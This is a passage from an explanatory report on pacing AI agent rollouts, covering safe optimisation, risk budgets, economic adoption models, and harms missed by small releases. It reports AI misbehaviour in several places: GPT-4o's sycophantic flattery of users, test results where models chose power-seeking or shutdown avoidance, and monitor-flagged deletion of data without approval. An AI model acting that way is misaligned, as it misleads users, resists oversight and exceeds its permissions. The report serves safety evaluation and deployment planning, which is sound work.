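lower bound at a safe setting − L × distance to the new setting ≥ safety threshold

L is the most that the result can change per unit of distance. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant.

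Suppose a warehouse robot must always stop at least 50 cm from a person, and each extra kilometre an hour reduces the gap by at most 20 cm. Tests at 3 km/h show that the gap is at least 110 cm. SafeOpt can then allow speeds up to 6 km/h, because 110 − 3 × 20 = 50. Tests at 6 km/h may show that the gap is still more than 50 cm, which would allow another increase.

The algorithm considers the safe settings that might be the best and those that might allow the safe set to grow, then tests the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, it never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best it can reach. It may miss a better setting that it could reach only by crossing a dangerous range. The researchers tested the algorithm on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal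 cord injuries.

SafeOpt's guarantee assumes that similar settings give similar results, with a known limit, L, on how quickly those results can change. SafeOpt doesn't learn L from its tests. If the robot's margin can actually shrink by 40 cm for each kilometre an hour, the same tests at 3 km/h would still lead SafeOpt to allow 6 km/h, where the robot could hit someone. A larger L is safer but slows the rollout. With L set at 60 cm, the robot could go no faster than 4 km/h after the first tests. The proof also requires a safe starting point and a limit on how irregular the results can be, so that the calculated ranges are reliable.

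Few choices in an agent's rollout fit these conditions. A spending limit can rise by small amounts, but there is no obvious distance between renewing a blood-pressure drug and renewing an anti-clotting drug, or between reading a database and deleting it. SafeOpt also needs a measurement that shows how close a setting is to danger. A robot's stopping distance shows this on every trial, but if an injury occurs once in 10,000 renewals, almost every trial looks equally safe. An operator could use a more frequent warning sign, such as the share of renewals that pharmacists query, but would first have to show that it rises before patients get hurt.

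## How fast to widen: weighing harm against learning

A smaller stage limits how many people a bad agent can harm, but it also delays the benefits of a good agent, takes longer to reveal faults, and may reveal nothing about rare failures.

How strongly these effects conflict depends largely on how long harm takes to appear. Suppose the hypothetical nationwide prescription agent, which would handle a million requests a month at full scale, injures one patient in 10,000. The operator learns of each injury a month after it happens and stops the agent as soon as it learns of the first.

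| Share of requests | Average time until the operator hears of an injury | Patients injured by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 months | 2 |
| 10% | 1 month and 3 days | 11 |
| 100% | 1 month and 7 hours | 101 |

If the operator learned of injuries immediately, it would stop after an average of one injury whatever the size of the stage, and a larger stage would only be faster. All the other injuries in the table happen while the operator waits to hear about the first. If the operator cut the delay to three days, for example by phoning patients, a 10% stage would injure about two patients, the same as a 1% stage with a month's delay.

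A small stage also has a drawback if the agent is good. At 1%, 990,000 of the 1 million monthly requests go without whatever benefit the agent offers.

### Setting a risk budget

A ramp schedule sets the share of users or traffic that gets the new version at each stage. Some schedules are fixed in advance, such as the seven-day release that Apple's App Store offers developers for updates. A fixed schedule is easy to follow, but it moves at the same pace whether early results are excellent or barely acceptable.

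Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, developed an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage from the results so far. The operator first sets two numbers. The risk budget, B, is the total loss the rollout may cause, and the tolerance, δ, is the acceptable chance of exceeding it:

chance that the total loss reaches B ≤ δ

The loss from one user is her outcome with the old version minus her outcome with the new one. An outcome might be the number of minutes the agent saves her. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so the algorithm estimates the missing one from the control group.

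#### Dividing the tolerance among stages

Each stage t gets its own tolerance, Δₜ. The stages together respect the overall limit if:

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

Five stages at 1% each, for example, give a 4.9% overall chance of exceeding the budget. If the operator doesn't know how many stages there will be, it can divide the first stage's tolerance by the square of each later stage's number. An overall tolerance of 5% then allows about 3.1% for the first stage, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the rollout lasts.

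If the operator expects to repair the new version during the rollout, it can also hold back part of the budget for widening the release afterwards.

#### Updating after each stage

The algorithm starts with a prior for the average outcome of each version. The prior has a mean, μ₀, and a spread, σ₀, which expresses how unsure the operator is about that average. Individual outcomes vary around the average with spread σ. After n users, the updated estimate is:

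new mean = (μ₀/σ₀² + sum of outcomes/σ²) ÷ (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

new spread² = 1 ÷ (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

The new mean is a compromise between the prior and the data, and the data count for more as n grows. The algorithm then looks for the largest next group, m, for which:

z × spread of the total loss ≤ B − expected total loss

The total covers everyone who has had the new version so far and the next m users. For a stage tolerance of 1%, z is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean only 1% of the time. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in m. If no group size satisfies the condition, m is set to zero and the release stops.

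#### The first two stages, worked through

Suppose the budget is 100, the stage tolerance is 1%, individual outcomes have a spread of 1, and the prior for each version has mean 0 and spread 0.1. Before any data arrive, the expected loss is zero, and the squared spread of the total loss is 2σ²m + 2σ₀²m². The 2σ²m term comes from differences between individual users, which partly cancel out. The 2σ₀²m² term comes from doubt about the two averages. It grows with the square of m because a wrong guess about an average affects every user in the same direction. The condition becomes:

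0.02m² + 2m − 1,848 = 0

The solution is a first group of 258 users. If results from shadow mode justify a prior spread of 0.05, the solution rises to about 440.

An operator who chooses the narrower prior without good reason can exceed the budget in a single stage. If the new version is worse by 0.3 per user, 258 users lose about 77 in total, which is within the budget, but 440 users lose about 132, which is over it.

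The second group depends on what happened to the first. Suppose the prior spread was 0.1, the control group also had 258 users and averaged 0, and the tolerance is again 1%, with the whole budget available:

| New version's average in the first stage | Size of the next group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 worse than the old version | 97 |
| The same | 280 |
| 0.1 better | 722 |

When the versions look equal, the operator knows more about both than before. The group still barely grows, because the operator can't be sure how much of the budget it has already used. The first 258 users might have done better or worse on the old version, and that uncertainty alone has a spread of about 21.

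The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half of the users, the share at which a comparison with the control group is most precise, so the operator needs another rule for expanding from half to everyone.

#### How the algorithm performed

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. In one set, the new version began worse than the old one and improved at every stage. With a small budget and a low tolerance, some of these releases never reached half of the users because poor early results had used up the budget. Reserving part of the budget or tolerance for later stages made the release faster overall.

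They also applied the algorithm to summary data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, with simulated individual results because the real ones were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a formal budget. That schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm would have chosen with a tolerance of 1% and a budget of 1,500, of which only 400 was available in the early stages. An operator could use the method to find out how much risk it had implicitly accepted in past rollouts.

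Li and colleagues tested safety most directly by running 5,000 simulations for each of five kinds of outcome, with a tolerance of 5%. For four of them, including yes-or-no results and results with occasional extreme values, releases exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time. For the fifth, the new version got worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it set the size of each group using results from earlier stages, when the version was doing less damage.

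### Why the algorithm doesn't fit most agents

The failed test reflects a real danger for agents, because their results can get worse as a wider rollout attracts more attackers. The algorithm also makes several assumptions that suit a website better than a safety-critical agent.

The formulas use averages, which are a poor guide to rare injuries. Suppose an operator counts only injuries and sees none in the first stage. Every outcome is then zero, so the estimated spread is also zero, and the formulas allow the release to jump straight to half of all users. But with an injury rate of one in 10,000, a stage of 258 users would have no injuries about 97% of the time.

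Its budget also nets gains against losses, so a new version that saves most users a few minutes could injure a patient and still have budget left. For a safety-critical agent, the operator should keep a separate budget for serious harm and not let gains in convenience replenish it.

The algorithm assumes no interference between users. If the new version also makes results worse in the control group, the operator deducts too little from the budget.

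Finally, it assumes that all results from one stage are in before the next begins. If an operator doubles the release every week and injuries take a month to appear, the first week's injuries appear when the release is 16 times as large. The operator can make each stage last longer than the delay, or deduct the expected harm of recent tasks before their results arrive.

The rule of three gives a cruder schedule for rare injuries. After n requests without an injury, it puts the upper bound on the injury rate at 3/n per request. If the operator allows at most three expected injuries per stage at that bound, each stage can include as many requests as all earlier stages combined. An agent with 10,000 injury-free requests would then need seven more injury-free stages to pass a million. If the operator allows only one expected injury per stage, each stage can add just a third to the total, and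 the same growth takes 17 stages. This schedule needs no control group or prior, but it still assumes that injuries are discovered before the next stage and that the agent and its users stay the same.

### Why economists disagree about pace

Economists have studied the same choice for society as a whole, asking how quickly to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers range from waiting several decades to using it everywhere immediately. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) favours slow adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) favours a limited test. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that fast adoption can be best. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap on the rate of growth.

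| Model | How people learn about the harm | Can they go back? | Best pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Often not | Slow at first, then faster |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a test, with the first users teaching the most | Yes | A small test, then release or withdrawal |
| Gans | In proportion to use | One version yes, one no | Often everywhere at once if yes, often partial if no |
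| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By waiting and by use | No | Up to a cap that changes with the evidence |

#### Learning by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology grows more productive each year than the old one, but it may also lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back and suffer lasting damage. An industry should adopt it only when:

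yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that an industry can't switch back. In the paper's example, these start at 20%, 5% and 50%. Their product is 0.005, so an industry should wait until the yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of what it would lose by being unable to switch back.

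In the model, the probability of a disaster, μ, falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The industries that could do the least damage adopt the technology first, and adoption later speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the huge later gains. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

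These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast how long AI adoption should take. The result depends on assuming that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. An operator can learn about some of an agent's dangers this way, for instance when researchers publish a new kind of attack or another company's agent fails first. But the operator has to run its own agent to find out how often it misjudges patients.

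An operator can also change η. If clinics keep enough staff to handle renewals by hand, they can return to the old process after a disaster. Halving η has the same effect in the formula as halving the probability of a disaster.

#### Learning from a small test

Guerreiro and colleagues consider an AI developer that can release a product to everyone or to a limited group first. The chance that a test with m users produces useful information is:

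(m/κ)ᵅ

κ is the number of users needed to learn for certain, and α is less than 1. With α = ½ and κ = 100,000, a test with 1,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information and one with 25,000 has a 50% chance. The first users therefore teach the most, and so some testing is always worthwhile in the model when the risk is too high for immediate release.

The best size for the test is:

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

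up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population. Λ compares the expected later gain per person from the information with the expected loss from each extra tester now. For a population of one million, with the same α and κ, a ratio of 0.1 gives a test of 25,000 people. A ratio of 0.2 gives 100,000.

An unregulated developer will use a ratio that is too high, because it bears only part of the harm to outsiders and tends to be optimistic. It will test on too many people, and will sometimes skip a test that society would want. Making the developer pay for damage afterwards doesn't fully correct this, since an optimist doesn't expect to pay much. A tax based on the developer's own beliefs would give it a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that a regulator decide whether a product needs a test, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

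Their model assumes that withdrawal ends the harm. If a release can't be reversed, test results come too late to help, so the ratio falls to zero and, under the model, a risky product should not be tested. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real case of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks. The example fits only partly, because Anthropic's main stated aim was to give defenders time to repair their software.

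#### Learning in proportion to use

Gans assumes that people discover harm only through use, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of people using the technology. In his two-period model, each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. People choose how widely to use it in the first period, see whether harm appears, and choose again for the second.

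Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and later results count 90% as much as present ones. The table gives the best level of use in the first period. It is calculated from the model's payoffs because the solutions in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If people learn by use and can go back | If people learn by use and can't go back |
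|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, using it everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But doing so also reveals for certain whether it is harmful, and the 70% chance of continuing safely is worth 0.63. Fast adoption is therefore worthwhile on average if people can reverse it. If they can't, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists bolder.

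Gans and Guerreiro both assume that people learn from use, and both consider reversible releases. Their advice differs because they make different assumptions about how much people learn from the first few users. In Gans's model, 1% of users provide 1% of the chance of finding the harm, so a small test has no special value. But if a fault affects one task in 50, people can learn nearly everything from a small test, and releasing the agent to everyone adds only harm. Gans's assumption is closer to the truth for a fault that affects one task in a million.

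Gans's model also has no delay between seeing harm and stopping it. At full scale, the prescription agent injured 100 more patients while its operator waited for the first report, even though the operator could switch it off at any moment. A rollout is reversible in Gans's sense only if the operator can undo or prevent most of the harm after learning of the fault.

Gans calls the alternative to learning by use "lab learning" and says it may be the cheapest way to learn. It works best when the laboratory resembles real use, as in drug testing, and worst when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Simulation, replay and shadow mode are forms of lab learning. An operator should learn what it can from them before exposing anyone to the agent, then choose the size of the first live stage based on the questions that remain.

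#### A cap on growth

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Use can only grow in their model, so a company that expands too fast can't correct the mistake. Waiting can help because a side effect may take years to appear however many people use the technology, and because new information can change the meaning of earlier results.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on use that a regulator revises as evidence arrives. At each date the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The company may stay below the cap. If it does so despite knowing at least as much as the regulator and worrying less about harm, society does at least as well as it would at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know or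 want. They also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later, which isn't true of other policies with the same guarantee. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

The proof doesn't show how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator has to estimate the harm and how fast evidence will arrive, and both are hard to estimate for a new agent. California can limit the size of a driverless fleet, and officials could use that power to control how fast the fleet grows by raising the limit as evidence comes in. Because a company can withdraw cars from the road, officials could allow faster growth than under the model, provided they can act quickly.

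### The cost of waiting

In the 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND estimated the harm of waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared policies that allowed the cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They tested each policy in 500 scenarios for how soon the cars would arrive, how quickly people would adopt them and how fast they would improve.

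Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over 15 years than waiting in nearly all of RAND's scenarios, and Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reported that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. RAND found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

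About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, a figure RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* takes from a speech by Mark Rosekind, then head of the federal road-safety regulator. If cars that were 10% safer did all the driving, about 3,500 fewer people would die each year. Early release also lets the cars improve sooner, so it doesn't delay the nearly perfect car, and under those conditions waiting has no advantage.

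But the operator has to know that its cars are 10% safer, and in 2017 nobody could have shown this before release because it would have taken hundreds of millions of miles of driving. RAND's comparison therefore supports releasing a car known to be slightly safer much more strongly than releasing one that might be. The results also depend on people continuing to accept the cars after early accidents.

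The scenarios were projections, and RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool that lets readers enter their own assumptions, describes the forces behind them as "deeply uncertain". Actual deployment has been far slower than the wide use Kalra and Groves considered. At about one death per 100 million miles, 35,200 deaths correspond to roughly 3.5 trillion miles of driving a year, and Waymo's whole driverless record up to June 2026 is less than 0.01% of that. Waymo's cars also seem to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers, so their record is weak evidence of what happens when a company releases cars that are only slightly safer.

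The same reasoning can apply to agents that prevent harm. Suppose the prescription agent prevents one injury for every 5,000 requests, because patients who would have run out of medicine get it in time. At full scale, it would prevent 200 injuries a month. If the agent causes one injury in 10,000 requests, it prevents 100 more injuries a month than it causes. If it causes one in 1,000, it causes 800 more than it prevents.

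The operator could release this agent to everyone and stop after a month if the reports are bad, or run it at 1% for two months and then decide. Starting at 1% results in 198 more injuries than full release if the agent is good, and 784 fewer if it is bad. By this count, the small stage reduces expected injuries only if the chance that the agent is bad is above about 20%. If a bad agent would instead injure one patient in 100, that threshold falls to 2%.

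In this comparison, the case for a fast rollout depends heavily on the worst failure rate the operator still considers plausible. Testing that rules out very high rates strengthens that case, even if it provides no information about lower ones. The calculation also treats an injury the agent causes as equal to one it fails to prevent, an assumption many patients and regulators would reject.

### Competition

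A company that waits delays benefits and loses sales. Some of those sales go to rivals, and society loses nothing if a customer gets an equally good product from one of them. Competition therefore makes the company lose more by waiting than society does.

Suppose two companies each have an agent that needs six more months of testing. Releasing it early would cost each company 20 in damage claims. A company that releases first takes 30 in sales from the other. If both wait, neither gains or loses. If only one releases early, it gains 10 and the other loses 30. If both do, each loses 20. Each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both end up with a loss they would have avoided if both had waited.

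Companies can move too fast even without a rival. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each company bears only part of the damage it causes. In one example, a company whose technology would do damage worth four times its output would lose only twice its output. Companies may even adopt the most dangerous uses first, if those uses are profitable and the harm falls on others. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which can damage a democracy while making money for social media platforms.

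For such cases they suggest letting low-damage industries adopt freely while keeping high-damage ones out until a set date. The equivalent for agents would be to allow routine prescription renewals early and make every company wait before its agent can prescribe anything new. This rule removes the advantage of releasing first, as long as all competitors must wait.

Competition can also reward caution. A company whose agent injures someone may lose customers to a safer rival, and a serious accident can end its business, as it did for Cruise. This incentive works best when customers can tell which product is safer, which is difficult when serious failures are rare. A company may also see less reason to be careful if it expects a rival's accident to damage trust in the whole industry.

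A national gate doesn't bind companies abroad. Officials who fear that another country will get ahead may loosen their own requirements, much as the two companies cut short their testing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Lian and Schaab (2026) on how such competition affects countries' incentives to regulate.

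## What small releases fail to reveal

However carefully an operator sets the pace, a small release can reveal only harms that occur during it and that somebody notices. Six kinds of harm tend to escape:

| Harm | Why a small release misses it | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured | None of the chosen measures gets worse | Open-ended testing by experts who can block a release |
| Delayed | It appears after the stage has ended | Following early users for longer |
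| Rare | There are too few tasks for it to occur | Forecasts based on the riskiest cases |
| From attackers | A small target isn't worth attacking | Paid attackers who can adapt |
| From interaction | New agents seldom meet each other | A full release in one self-contained place |
| From changed behaviour | The agent acts differently once restrictions end | Lifting one restriction at a time and continuing to monitor |

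### Harms nobody measured

Running a canary longer or on more users won't reveal a fault that doesn't affect the metrics the operator chose. If the fault improves one of those metrics, more data will only make the operator more confident in a harmful version.

#### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw possible risks to mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

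The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
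- In a comparison with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI launched an update that had good results even though a few testers had a bad feeling about it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

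A larger comparison would probably have given OpenAI stronger evidence for the wrong decision, because people often like being agreed with. Both the training and the comparison also used thumbs-up ratings, so the comparison was a poor independent check on the training. A slower rollout could still have limited the harm. Releasing the update to 1% of users would have reached up to five million people a week, probably enough to produce the same complaints.

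OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user comparisons look good. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give feedback. The new tests should catch sycophancy but not problems nobody has thought to measure. Expert testers might notice those problems, although they will also raise false alarms. An operator could require anyone who overrules a tester to explain in writing why the concern is wrong.

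#### Degraded answers from Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

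Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups. It gave several reasons why the faults were hard to detect:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations didn't register the decline that users noticed. They were also noisy.
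- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.
- The word-selection fault came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

The share of misrouted requests also understated how many people were affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during this period. Even if misrouting had stayed at 0.8% of requests and been random, a user would have had a 30% chance of encountering it within 45 requests. In practice, a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had a long run of bad answers. An operator should therefore count affected users as well as affected requests.

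The routing fault grew twentyfold in under four weeks without any new version of the model. A canary that ended in early August couldn't have revealed that growth. Anthropic's most useful remedy was therefore to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy. It fixed the routing on 4 September, and the correction reached the last platform two weeks later.

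#### Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code had similar trouble the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes between 4 March and 16 April 2026.

The first change reduced how long the agent reasoned by default, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It reversed the change on 7 April. A later change told the agent to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

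The remaining change, made on 26 March, contained a bug that appeared only in old sessions. The three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code.

Anthropic promised broader tests for every change to the agent's standing instructions, and said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. A canary with a control group could have separated the effects of the three changes if it had a good measure of success. If the success rate falls from 80% to 77%, an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm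 rate needs about 2,900 tasks from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### Delayed harms

Some faults take time to develop. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the work of resuming a session when a user returned after more than an hour. The software was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The agent kept working, with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

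The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour would never trigger it. Operators should include old sessions in their tests, such as ones with a full memory, an expired password, or a task abandoned a week earlier.

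Other delayed harms develop in the user. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports her decision to stop taking a medicine, then become ill two months later. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so generally.

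A two-week canary can't detect harms that take longer than two weeks to appear. An operator can look for them by keeping part of the control group on the old version after the wider release. Suppose that after three months, one user in 200 has come to harm with the new version and one in 400 with the old. With 10,000 people in each group, that would be 50 cases against 25, enough to suggest a real difference.

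By the time this comparison gives a result, most users will have had the new version for three months. The comparison can limit how long harm continues but can't prevent it, so an agent that could cause severe, irreversible harm still needs a longer stage with few users.

### Rare harms

By the rule of three, if a small stage handles n requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3/n, which could mean many failures at full scale. An operator can learn more from the same requests by estimating how close each one came to failure.

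A small release can miss harmful behavior because a language model chooses its words partly at random. It may answer the same request safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a bad output its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of requests to forecast what will happen with many more.

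#### How the forecast works

The method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests, for example from a small beta test.
2. For each request, estimate p, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour.
3. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The line has the form:

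ln(share of requests that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer requests have high scores. Among n requests, the riskiest should score at about the level that only a share 1/n of requests exceed. Solving for that score gives:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the tail is approximately a straight line on this scale. Every tenfold increase in requests then multiplies −ln p for the riskiest request by the same factor.

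Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, the riskiest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad output and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. For these, −ln p is 6.9 and 9.2, so the factor is 0.75. Using only these two points, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Chance that it produces a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 1 in 180 |
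| 100,000 | 3.9 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 1 in 18 |

If the operator had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests, it would have had at most about an 11% chance of seeing any bad output.

Risk can also build up when no single request is very dangerous. The chance of at least one bad output among n requests, with one answer to each, is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

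For 10,000 requests with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, that is 63%.

#### How accurate it was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000 requests. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

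The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Error with the tail method | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen risk level | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is large, a factor of about 50. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and forecasts for the riskiest request differed from the true value by less than two percentage points on average. The tail method underestimated the danger from that request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

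Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose harmful actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a harmful choice were off by five percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in cases where no test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when an operator most needs a forecast.

The forecasting method was tested mostly on the chance of a particular sentence or keyword, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. Chance can easily skew a forecast based on ten values. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same population as the sample, and it wasn't tested against attackers who adapt.

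Even so, the method suits a staged rollout, because a canary supplies a sample of real requests. The operator could rerun each request many times in an isolated copy of the system, with simulated tools so that nothing takes effect. The ten closest calls would then be informative even if no patient had been harmed. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

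#### Later methods

Rerunning requests thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, as in the replay method for past cases:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [chance under the original ÷ chance under the copy] × h

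Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each harmful one. The estimated risk is then 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Their results also show how misleading a single answer can be. When the model Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An ordinary rewording of one request also raised the model's chance of answering it harmfully from about one in eight million to 28%.

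The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model needs the developer's help to use the method. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering. They leave to future work the failures that may depend on an agent's long series of actions.

Another approach is to test a new model on conversations from the previous one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour for three OpenAI models, across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. A forecast that repeated the old model's rates might also correlate well, because some types of misbehaviour are always more common. Where the actual rate had changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than that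 simple forecast in eight of 11 categories. Where the rate had changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only three of nine.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation of this kind, in which Astra redid the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had a flag at the highest level, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks. The simulation also can't show whether Astra would have gone wrong earlier in a task, because another model had done the earlier turns.

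### Attackers who wait for a bigger target

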